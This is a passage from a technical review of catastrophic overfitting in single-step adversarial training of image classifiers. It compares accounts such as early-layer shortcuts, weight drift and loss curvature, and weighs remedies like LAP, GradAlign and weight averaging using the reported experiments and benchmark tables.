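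This measurement alone can't show that the early layers changed most. Noise in the first layer passes through every later layer before it reaches the output, so if a later layer amplified its input more strongly, the first layer would also look more sensitive.

Lin et al. therefore also computed each layer's singular values, which depend only on that layer's weights. A singular value is the factor by which a layer stretches its input along one of its main directions. These values were fairly even before the collapse. Afterwards, the large values in the early layers were nearly three times as high, so those layers themselves had changed.

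Zhao and colleagues (2024) likewise found that the jump in activation differences occurred in the first part of the network, and that penalising these differences helped only there.

### What is a pseudo-robust shortcut?

Lin et al. explain the sensitivity by "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which are ways of classifying images that withstand single-step attacks without making the network robust to stronger ones. They associate these shortcuts with large weights in the early layers. The shortcut in the injection study was a known pattern in the images, whereas Lin et al. define theirs only by its effect on accuracy under attack.

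To test the idea, they removed weights from a network that had already collapsed.

| Weights removed | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, layers 1 to 5 | Fell from 26% to 6% as they removed more | Rose slightly |
| Small weights, layers 1 to 5 | Hardly changed | Hardly changed |
| Largest 10%, layers 1 to 5 | Fell by 22 points | Rose to 2.65% |
| Large weights, layers 14 to 17 | Smaller effect | Smaller effect |

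Damaging an ordinary robust network should lower its accuracy against both FGSM and PGD. Here, accuracy fell against FGSM but rose against PGD, which suggests that the large early weights helped the network against FGSM and made it worse against PGD. Lin et al. conclude that dependence on the shortcuts triggers catastrophic overfitting.

The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. An accuracy of 2.65% is well below the 10% expected from guessing, so the network was still not robust in any useful sense. The gap between the two attacks closed mainly because accuracy under FGSM fell from 26% to about 4%. Even the initial 26% is hard to reconcile with the claim that the shortcuts defend almost perfectly against single-step attacks. The network had also collapsed before the test, so the result shows only what it relied on afterwards and can't identify what started the collapse.

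Clearer evidence for the location comes from He and colleagues, who removed a single first-layer channel from a collapsed network. The network lost most of its accuracy under FGSM, but its clean accuracy did not fall.

Zhao and colleagues, whose backdoor study linked the collapse to outlying weights, got mixed results from fine-tuning. With RS-FGSM, retraining only the first few layers failed, but resetting those layers to random values, freezing them and retraining the rest kept all three runs stable. This fits a fault in the early layers, but fine-tuning the whole network had worked equally well, and with FGSM-MEP, resetting and freezing the early layers kept only one run in three stable.

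### Disturbing the weights during training

Lin et al. tried to stop the shortcuts from forming with a method called Layer-Aware Adversarial Weight Perturbation (LAP). At every training step, LAP computes one gradient and uses it twice. It moves the image in the usual way, and it moves the weights of each layer l in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\nu_l = \lambda_l\, \|w_l\|\, \frac{\nabla_{w_l} L}{\|\nabla_{w_l} L\|}$$

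The network then trains on the perturbed image with the perturbed weights. The factor λ sets how far each layer moves, relative to the size of its weights, and it shrinks from the first layer to the last:

$$\lambda_l = \beta\left(1 - \left(\frac{\ln l}{\ln(L+1)}\right)^{\gamma}\right)$$

Here L is the number of layers (in the first formula it was the loss), and β sets the overall strength. With γ = 0.3, the value Lin et al. use, the first layer of a 17-layer network gets the full β, the second 35% of it, the fifth 16%, the ninth 8%, and the last less than 1%.

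The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at the end of training, averaged over three seeds.

| Training method | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with LAP | 41.24% | 24.07% | 15.17% | 7.12% |
| RS-FGSM | 42.88% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| RS-FGSM with LAP | 43.14% | 26.04% | 15.69% | 8.04% |
| N-FGSM | 44.21% | 30.25% | 18.58% | 0.00% |
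| N-FGSM with LAP | 44.97% | 30.60% | 19.55% | 8.85% |
| Ten-step PGD | 46.37% | 33.13% | 21.98% | 10.88% |

LAP prevented catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, in a WideResNet-34, and in runs of 200 epochs. It adds only 7% to the training time, but β needs tuning and ranged from 0.001 to 0.48 across settings.

It also worked in a small vision transformer, which is built around attention instead of convolutions. Plain FGSM training of the transformer was stable at 12/255 but collapsed at 16/255, so this architecture seems less prone to the problem. Lin et al. measured individual layers only in the convolutional network, so we don't know whether a transformer's early layers also change first.

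LAP's success is weak evidence about where the collapse happens. Perturbing only the first layer did not prevent the collapse. Perturbing all layers equally lowered clean accuracy substantially, which is a reason to perturb the later layers less even if the collapse involves them.

LAP also does not have to target a shortcut to work. A version with random weight perturbations avoided the collapse at 16/255 too, with 11.22% accuracy under AutoAttack. An older method, adversarial weight perturbation, targets the weights much as LAP does but undoes each perturbation after the training step, and its accuracy fell to 0.00%. LAP may work because its perturbations accumulate and keep the weights moving. An earlier penalty on abnormal adversarial examples, which the group that developed LAP derived from a different explanation, gave similar robustness at 16/255.

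### A collapse in steps of 100 batches

Pan looked at a collapse in finer detail, using plain FGSM training of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Alongside the current weights w, Pan saved their exponential moving average w̄, which training updates after every batch:

$$\bar{w} \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar{w} + 0.0005\,w$$

Between two successive saves, the current weights lost most of their robustness.

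| Measurement | Current weights, before | Current weights, 100 batches later | Averaged weights, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% | 44% to 46% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% | |
| Cosine between FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.75 to 0.83 |

The cosine was still 0.82 at the last checkpoint before the collapse. This is hard to reconcile with Pan's other measurements, in which the cosine declined for 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. Those curves were smoothed, which can make an abrupt drop look gradual, and the timing may differ between runs. The gradual decline is therefore uncertain evidence that the attack weakens well before robustness falls.

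The averaged weights stayed robust after 100 batches, but the newest weights make up only about 5% of the average by then, so it could hardly have collapsed. Pan also checked longer records, the training curves released with the benchmark by Pan and Yao, which include 11 collapses on CIFAR-10. In four of those runs, the average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the current weights did, and in the other seven it stayed robust until training ended. On CIFAR-100, the average collapsed in all nine runs that Pan could analyse, 1 to 29 epochs after the current weights.

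All the checkpoint measurements also depend on a correction for batch normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network using stored means and variances. The stored values do not match the averaged weights, so Pan recomputed them from 4,096 training images before each evaluation. Without this correction, the averaged network does no better than guessing, and Pan reports that "the entire effect disappears". Recomputing these statistics is common practice when averaging weights, but the network shown to be robust is therefore the averaged weights together with the recomputed statistics.

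Pan also followed 1,000 validation images through the collapse, counting an image as lost once PGD-10 had fooled the network on it at three consecutive checkpoints. The images lost early had a median margin of 1.02 before the collapse, compared with 1.62 for the others. Margins measured in one network also helped to predict the order of failure in another (rank correlation −0.45), so the order depends on the images as well as the training run.

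### From the averaged weights to the collapsed ones

To find out what the training loss does between a robust network and a collapsed one, Pan evaluated the networks on a straight line between them:

$$w(\alpha) = \bar{w} + \alpha\,(w - \bar{w})$$

The network has the averaged weights at α = 0 and the current weights at α = 1. Pan varied α for 12 pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after it, and recomputed the FGSM attack at each value.

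The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every line. On the six lines from after the collapse, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value, and the steepest part of the drop began at an α of about 0.6 to 0.8. The collapsed end did not have a lower training loss than the averaged end.

The training loss never rises much along the straight line from the robust weights to the collapsed ones. Pan concludes that the network "did not find a better minimum" but moved sideways in the loss landscape. However, the network took a different path during training, and the loss could have behaved differently along it.

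### Early layers or late ones?

Pan's account of where the weights changed seems to contradict the layer study. Pan compared the weights before and after the collapse in one run and found that eight large convolutions in the last two of the network's four stages accounted for 58% of the squared change.

But a standard ResNet18 has exactly eight full-size convolutions in those stages, and they contain about 92% of its weights. If these are the eight that Pan counted, the remaining 8% of the weights account for 42% of the change, and the average squared change per weight is roughly nine times as large outside the late convolutions. The late layers would then have the largest total change because they contain most of the weights, even though individual weights changed more elsewhere, which is compatible with Lin et al.'s findings.

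Pan also tried to undo the collapse by restoring part of the network. Returning the most changed fifth of the weight tensors (the blocks of weights that make up the layers) to their earlier values raised validation accuracy under PGD-10 from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% for the healthy network. Restoring an equally large random selection lowered accuracy to 1.0%. The most changed tensors therefore matter more than others, but much of the damage lies outside them or in how the layers work together. Restoring only the first few layers would test Lin et al.'s claim more directly.

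### Resetting the weights to their average

If the averaged weights stay robust, a collapsing network can return to them. Pan's rule checks accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images after each epoch. When that accuracy is more than eight points below its best value so far, the rule replaces the current weights with the average. It then waits at least three epochs before another replacement and makes at most five per run.

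*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* proposed a similar check in 2020. Its method tested the network for collapse every 20 batches and, if it found one, switched to PGD training for 20 batches at a time until the network recovered.

Pan based the eight-point threshold on earlier runs. Healthy runs never fell more than 6.5 points below their best, while collapsing runs fell at least 9.6 points in the first bad epoch. In one run, a threshold of eight gave 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of ten, the reset came an epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.94%.

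The main results use a different training method from the FGSM run above, with added penalties that keep the network's outputs on clean and attacked images close together. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without the reset rule, and none of four collapsed with it. The runs with the rule averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 50.49% for PGD training with averaged weights.

Most of this robustness comes from the training method. The rule acted in only one of the four CIFAR-10 runs and never on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet. One random seed collapsed without the rule but not with it, even though the rule never acted in that run, so chance differences between runs also affected the results. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

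In a control on the run that needed rescuing, Pan reset the weights once at epoch 18, regardless of validation accuracy, and the network reached 49.99%. This result is better evidence for the reset and shows that it can save a run if it comes early enough.

The reset rule does not fix plain FGSM training, where it gave 38.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as averaged weights without resets. When Pan removed the limits on how often the weights could be reset, the rule reset them 68 times in 100 epochs, each time to an average that was itself losing robustness.

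### Drift or shortcut?

Pan's explanation relies on how gradient descent works. If v is the direction in which the weights drift and η is the learning rate, the expected movement along v in one step is

$$-\eta\,\nabla L \cdot v$$

where L is again the training loss. If the loss is flat in that direction, this is close to zero. Training then neither pushes the network towards the collapse nor pulls it back, and only the randomness of the batches moves it. On the shortcut reading, the loss slopes down towards the collapse, so training drives the network there.

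Accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, favours the shortcut reading. It doubled at the collapse in the run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked, and it also rose in Pan's runs. Such a sudden doubling would normally come with a much lower training loss.

The nearly constant loss on Pan's lines seems to contradict this, but it may hide a real gain. Pan trained with softened labels that give the correct class a target of 0.64 and each of the other nine classes 0.04. Even a network that matches these targets exactly has a loss of

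$$-0.64\ln 0.64 - 9 \times 0.04\ln 0.04 \approx 1.44$$

while guessing gives about 2.30. If the loss on Pan's lines uses these softened labels, as training does, it has little room to vary. Suppose it is 1.9. A change of 7.5% is then 0.14, which is almost a third of the distance to the lowest possible value.

The lines also start from the averaged weights rather than the current weights just before the collapse. Averaging often lowers the loss by itself, so a collapsed network that only matches the loss of the averaged weights may still have a lower loss than it had 100 batches earlier. Comparing the loss of the current weights at successive saves, without softened labels, would show whether the loss falls when the network collapses.

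Pan's drift argument also assumes that the drift has no persistent bias. Pan says this assumption fails for plain FGSM training, where a biased drift pulls the average along, and gives this as the reason resetting fails there. But the batch-by-batch measurements and the lines between weights come from plain FGSM training, while the no-bias argument concerns the method with the added penalties. A persistent bias means that something keeps moving the weights in one direction, which is what the shortcut reading predicts.

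The argument that random drift cancels out in the average also has a gap. Fluctuations around a fixed point do cancel out, but they would not carry the weights away from it. In a random walk, where each step starts from the end of the last, the average position moves too. After 100 steps of length 1, the expected squared distance from the start is 100 for the walker and about 34 for its average position. If the weights drift this way, averaging would delay the collapse without preventing it, as in the benchmark runs where the average collapsed later.

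The timing gives a little more support to a systematic push. Pan's three FGSM runs all collapsed between epochs 19 and 21, and purely random drift would probably have spread the collapses out more. The shared learning-rate schedule could also explain the similarity, though.

These objections still allow a combined account. Random movement might first take the weights to a region where FGSM works poorly, and training might then push the network further because relying on a shortcut lowers the loss. Pan's fluctuation measurements are compatible with this. In the last 3,000 batches before the collapse, the variance of the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions rose by a factor of 150 to 280, and its successive values became more strongly correlated. Such changes often occur when a system is about to tip from one stable state into another, because the forces that return it to the first state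 are weakening.

For plain FGSM training, the shortcut explanation accounts for the rise in accuracy and the biased drift better than purely random drift does. Neither study measured the slope of the training loss in the direction of the collapse. Pan's study is a single-author preprint with only three or four runs in each main setting.

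## Do these accounts compete with the curvature account?

These accounts mostly do not compete with the curvature account. In the curvature account, FGSM fails when the loss around an image stops being close to linear, because a single gradient step then no longer finds the damaging perturbations. All of the other accounts are compatible with this. They differ over why the network becomes so non-linear, which the curvature account does not explain, and over whether curvature starts the collapse or only accompanies it.

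### When a step uphill lowers the loss

An abnormal adversarial example (AAE) requires a curved loss surface, and a short calculation shows how much curvature it takes. Let g be the gradient at the point where the FGSM step begins, s the vector of its signs, and H the Hessian. To second order, a step of size ε changes the loss by

$$L(x+\epsilon s) - L(x) \approx \epsilon\, g \cdot s + \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2 s^{\top} H s = \epsilon \|g\|_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2 s^{\top} H s$$

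Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. It equals g·s because each entry times its sign is its absolute value. For RS-FGSM, x is the random starting point and ε is the step size.

The term ε‖g‖₁ is the gain that the tangent plane predicts, and it is never negative. The loss can therefore fall only if the curvature term is negative and outweighs it:

$$s^{\top} H s < -\frac{2\|g\|_1}{\epsilon}$$

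Suppose that ‖g‖₁ = 10 and ε = 0.03, which is close to 8/255. The predicted gain is 0.30, and an AAE requires sᵀHs to be below about −667. If it is −1000, the curvature term is −0.45 and the loss falls by 0.15 overall. The loss rises by 0.05 over the first third of the step and returns to its starting value after two thirds.

An AAE therefore always involves a failure of local linearity, and this remains true without the second-order approximation. Li and Yu measure non-linearity by the gap between the actual loss and the tangent plane's prediction:

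$$\xi = |L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta \cdot g|$$

If the plane predicts a rise of ε‖g‖₁ but the loss falls, the gap between the predicted and actual loss is larger than ε‖g‖₁. In the example, the gap is 0.45.

The loss can also be far from linear around an example that is not an AAE. With sᵀHs = −500, the loss rises by 0.075 instead of the predicted 0.30, so FGSM loses three quarters of its predicted effect, but the example still counts as normal. The count of zero AAEs at peak robustness in the AAE study therefore does not mean that the loss was still close to linear.

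### Does the usual measure capture the right curvature?

Most studies that measure curvature report the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which measures the loss's sharpest upward bend. An AAE requires the loss to bend downwards in the direction of the FGSM step. These two curvatures can vary independently. If sᵀHs were +1000 in the example, the loss would rise by 0.75, and FGSM would do more damage than the plane predicts.

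The smallest eigenvalue is more closely related to AAEs than the largest is. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so s has a squared length of 3,072. If sᵀHs = −1000, the curvature along s is about −0.33 per unit of squared length. The smallest eigenvalue must be at or below this value, but the largest could be 1 or 1,000. Two networks with the same largest eigenvalue can therefore differ greatly in how often FGSM lowers the loss.

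Strong upward curvature in a direction that FGSM does not take can still make FGSM a poor attack, because PGD may reach a higher loss there. The largest eigenvalue therefore helps indicate whether a better perturbation exists, but sᵀHs, which measures curvature along the FGSM step, is more relevant to whether that step itself works.

The networks in these studies are ResNets, which normally use the ReLU activation, so each logit is piecewise linear in the image once the batch-normalisation statistics are fixed. Within one linear piece, the cross-entropy loss is convex, so an attack step that stays inside the piece cannot lower it. An AAE can therefore arise only when the step crosses between pieces, and the exact Hessian at a single point does not capture the change in slope at those crossings. For such networks, H in the calculation above is best read as an average curvature over the whole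 step.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues estimated curvature by comparing gradients at a distance of 0.1 on either side of the image, which detects kinks within that distance. But if pixel values run from 0 to 1, an FGSM perturbation of 6/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.3, so the estimate covers only a small part of the attack's path.

A simple alternative would be to use the gap that Li and Yu measured, but without taking its absolute value. The signed gap would be negative where FGSM does less damage than predicted and positive where it does more, and FGSM training already computes every quantity needed to calculate it. Even with the absolute value, the average gap over the training set jumped when FGSM training collapsed and stayed negligible under TRADES, a multi-step training method.

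### Distorted intervals also need a curved loss

A similar argument applies to decision-boundary distortion, where the network is right at both ends of the FGSM line but wrong somewhere between them. If every logit were linear along that line, the points where the correct class beats all the others would form one unbroken stretch, so a network that was right at both ends would also be right everywhere between them. Distortion therefore requires non-linearity.

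Distorted intervals and AAEs are still different. With two classes, the network classifies an example correctly when the loss is below ln 2 (about 0.69). In the table, ‖g‖₁ = 10 and ε = 0.03 are fixed, while the starting loss and the curvature vary.

| Starting loss | sᵀHs | Highest loss on the line | Loss at full size | Distorted interval | AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1000 | 0.55 | 0.35 | No | Yes |
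| 0.66 | −1000 | 0.71 | 0.51 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.65 | −600 | 0.73 | 0.68 | Yes | No |

In all three cases, the loss rises and then falls before the end of the step. Whether a study records a distorted interval, an AAE or both depends on how close the image is to the boundary and how far the loss falls.

The diagnoses also overlap. Li and Yu start from local linearity, but they say the fixed size of the FGSM step is probably the main reason for the collapse, much as Kim and colleagues do. Their supporting proof is weak because it replaces the actual change in the loss with ε‖g‖₁, which assumes the linearity in question.

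### Cause or by-product?

A collapsed network resists FGSM but not PGD, although both attacks have the same budget. If the loss were exactly linear, PGD could not reach a higher loss than FGSM. So every collapse of this kind involves a non-linear loss, whatever triggered it. This argument covers only attacks that use the full budget. In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's DeepFool training run, the perturbations had become too short, which can happen even when the loss is linear.

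Any method that keeps the loss linear has to prevent catastrophic overfitting (CO), even if non-linearity is a late by-product of something else, so the GradAlign experiments provide only limited evidence about what causes CO. Their useful finding is that a network can satisfy the penalty and still learn to be robust.

The accounts differ more on what precedes FGSM's failure. Only the feature account explicitly explains the rise in curvature, so the other entries in the third column are inferences from the proposed mechanisms.

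| Account | What happens first | Source of the curvature | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | The network combines an easy, fragile feature with harder ones | Combining the features | Curvature stays low when the features do not overlap |
| Boundary distortion | Training at full size leaves mistakes at smaller sizes | The bend in the boundary around those mistakes | Distorted intervals appear by the time PGD accuracy starts to fall |
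| AAEs | The network trains on a few AAEs | Each further round of such training | Extra weight on AAEs brings the collapse forward |
| Label information | The network learns to read the label from the perturbation | The network's response to the perturbation | The random-label score rises before PGD accuracy falls |
| Early-layer shortcuts | Large weights form in the early layers | Amplification of small changes by those weights | Restoring the early layers restores robustness |
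| Weight drift | The weights wander where the training loss is flat | The region where the weights end up | The training loss does not fall at the collapse |

Several explanations in the table could apply to the same training run. A fragile feature might cause the network to change, and large early weights might be the mechanism. The clearest conflict is between weight drift and the shortcut explanations, because a useful shortcut should lower the training loss.

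The feature account has the most direct support for its claim about curvature, since projecting the photographs away from the planted patterns kept curvature low and prevented the collapse. On this account, feature learning raises curvature, which then makes FGSM ineffective. If label reading came first, high curvature could instead be a by-product of the network learning to respond to the perturbation.

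Both possibilities predict that suppressing curvature will prevent the collapse, so that test cannot distinguish them, but raising curvature could. Researchers could take a stable run, reward misaligned gradients for a few hundred batches, and then return to ordinary FGSM training. A lasting collapse would show that a burst of curvature is enough to trigger CO, while a quick recovery would suggest that something else has to sustain the collapse. Measuring the signed gap, the random-label score and PGD accuracy every few batches would help establish the order of events.

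### Curvature remedies on data with planted features

GradAlign and N-FGSM can both prevent the collapse on injected data, but Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues had to use stronger settings for some values of β than for others. In these runs, at ε = 6/255, stronger settings also lowered clean accuracy.

These results fit a combined account better than one based on curvature alone. The network, budget and training schedule stayed the same, so the pattern must have changed how hard it was for the method to keep training stable. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues explain that a larger β makes the pattern more useful for classification, so training pushes the network more strongly to rely on it.

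That explanation can hold only for part of the range of β. When β is far above ε, the pattern is robust and plain FGSM training does not collapse, so it needs no remedy. The required strength of the remedy should therefore rise as β approaches the collapse range and fall again beyond it. Finding the weakest remedy that works at each β would test the feature account numerically.

The N-FGSM result also shows that remedies are hard to separate by mechanism. N-FGSM adds noise to the training images and has no curvature penalty, yet it lowered the curvature of the loss too.

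### Did GradAlign fail at 16/255?

Published results for GradAlign at larger budgets conflict. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported no collapse on CIFAR-10 at budgets up to 16/255, but in Zhao and colleagues' April 2026 comparison, GradAlign collapsed in all three runs on CIFAR-10 at 16/255.

| Result at 16/255 | Checkpoint | Clean accuracy | PGD-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | End of training | 60.37% | 27.90% |
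| Zhao and colleagues | Best | 58.17% | 24.99% |
| Zhao and colleagues | End of training | 70.86% | 0.00% |

Lin and colleagues used the settings from GradAlign's official code and evaluated the final network, so their result independently supports the original claim. Their PGD-50 test also used 10 restarts.

It is unclear whether the comparison by Zhao and colleagues was fair to GradAlign, because the main text does not give the penalty's strength. A strength that suits a small budget may be too weak at 16/255. The training recipe also matters. When Lin and colleagues combined GradAlign with the wider noise of N-FGSM, they found suitable settings only after reducing the step size. The two studies also used slightly different networks, a PreActResNet-18 and a ResNet18.

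GradAlign collapsed in the 2026 comparison, but its best checkpoint before then had higher PGD-50 accuracy (24.99%) than the best checkpoint of RS-FGSM with the paper's own weight-outlier penalty (22.98%). GradAlign's clean accuracy at that checkpoint was 16 points lower. The GradAlign penalty seems to have worked for part of the run and then failed.

The final accuracies suggest that GradAlign, at whatever strength was used, did not keep the loss linear. The collapsed network classified 69.51% of the test images correctly under FGSM but none under PGD-10. So for roughly seven images in ten, PGD-10 found a damaging perturbation within the budget that FGSM missed, which would hardly be possible if the loss were still close to linear. These runs are therefore not examples of CO without non-linearity.

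Learning more from such a failure would require measuring gradient alignment every few batches at several penalty strengths. If a stronger penalty prevented the collapse, tuning would explain the conflict. If alignment stayed high until after PGD accuracy had fallen, that would be strong evidence against the curvature account, at least at the points where alignment is measured. GradAlign checks only one random point around the image, so it could miss high curvature elsewhere.

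### Remedies from different accounts under one protocol

The benchmark by Pan and Yao, also from April 2026, avoids some of these problems by training all methods with the same network, schedule and data. It includes remedies based on several of the accounts. The last three accuracy columns give results under AutoAttack, and the times are for CIFAR-10.

| Remedy | Idea behind it | Clean, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Time |
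|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | Local linearity | 79.39% | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 5,612 s |
| ELLE | Local linearity | 77.78% | 32.46% | 21.21% | 18.81% | 2,943 s |
| N-FGSM | Stronger noise | 78.59% | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 1,941 s |
| N-FGSM with AAER | AAEs | 77.67% | 47.38% | 22.74% | Not reported | 1,864 s |
| Checkpoints on the FGSM line | Boundary distortion | 84.80% | 38.33% | 18.83% | 11.94% | 2,121 s |
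| LIET | Label information | 80.68% | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 2,605 s |
| PGD with averaged weights | Multi-step training | 82.36% | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 7,027 s |

On CIFAR-10, GradAlign, N-FGSM and AAER are within 0.7 points of each other, although they are based on different ideas about catastrophic overfitting. LIET is about two points ahead, but so is FGSM-PGI, which does not target label information.

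The checkpoint method of Kim and colleagues has the highest clean accuracy in the table and low accuracy under AutoAttack. We would expect this pattern from training on smaller perturbations, and it is weak evidence about whether distortion causes the collapse. Under PGD-50, the method reached 51.46%, close to GradAlign's 52.87%, so a comparison using only PGD-50 would have missed most of the gap seen under AutoAttack.

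ELLE penalizes non-linearity with less computation than GradAlign, but its accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 varied widely between runs. The mean over three runs was 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27 points, which is consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 3%. Under PGD-10, the mean was 50.74% and the standard deviation was 3.46 points, so no run scored below about 46%. At least one network therefore looked robust to PGD-10 although AutoAttack broke it almost completely.

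Pan and Yao select checkpoints by PGD-10 accuracy, so their procedure could not have detected this failure and can also hide ordinary collapses. The table therefore shows how robust a network each remedy can produce, but not how reliably the remedy prevents CO.

The benchmark leaves out some accounts altogether, since it doesn't test any method that filters features out of the images, the layer-aware weight perturbations, or the penalty on outlying weights. To compare the accounts, it would be more useful to train every remedy to the end at several budgets, report how many runs collapsed, and check the remaining runs with AutoAttack.

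### Why a working remedy is weak evidence for its theory

Researchers often design a remedy from a theory and then present its success as support for the theory. How much support it gives depends on how likely the remedy would have been to work if the theory were false. Suppose that we give a theory a 50% chance of being right, and that its remedy would work with probability 90% if it is right and 70% if it is wrong. When the remedy works, the theory's probability rises only to

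$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.7} \approx 56\%$$

A remedy for CO probably has a high chance of working even if the theory that motivated it is false. Many remedies limit how much the network's outputs, activations or gradients can change around an image, and any such limit can keep FGSM effective. Researchers also tune their remedies until they work, and are less likely to publish the ones that never do.

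For example, the random start in RS-FGSM kept working at moderate perturbation budgets even as researchers found problems with two explanations for it, that it makes perturbations more varied and that it makes them shorter.

A better test keeps the remedy's general effects and removes only the part that is essential under the theory. PGD training restricted to the corners of the allowed cube was such a test for the variety explanation. If a control like this had a 20% chance of preventing the collapse when the theory is true and a 70% chance when it is false, a collapse would raise the theory's probability from 50% to about 73%. For LIET, the control could keep the output penalty but compute the perturbations for randomly chosen labels. For AAER, it could apply an equally strong logit penalty to the same number of normal examples.
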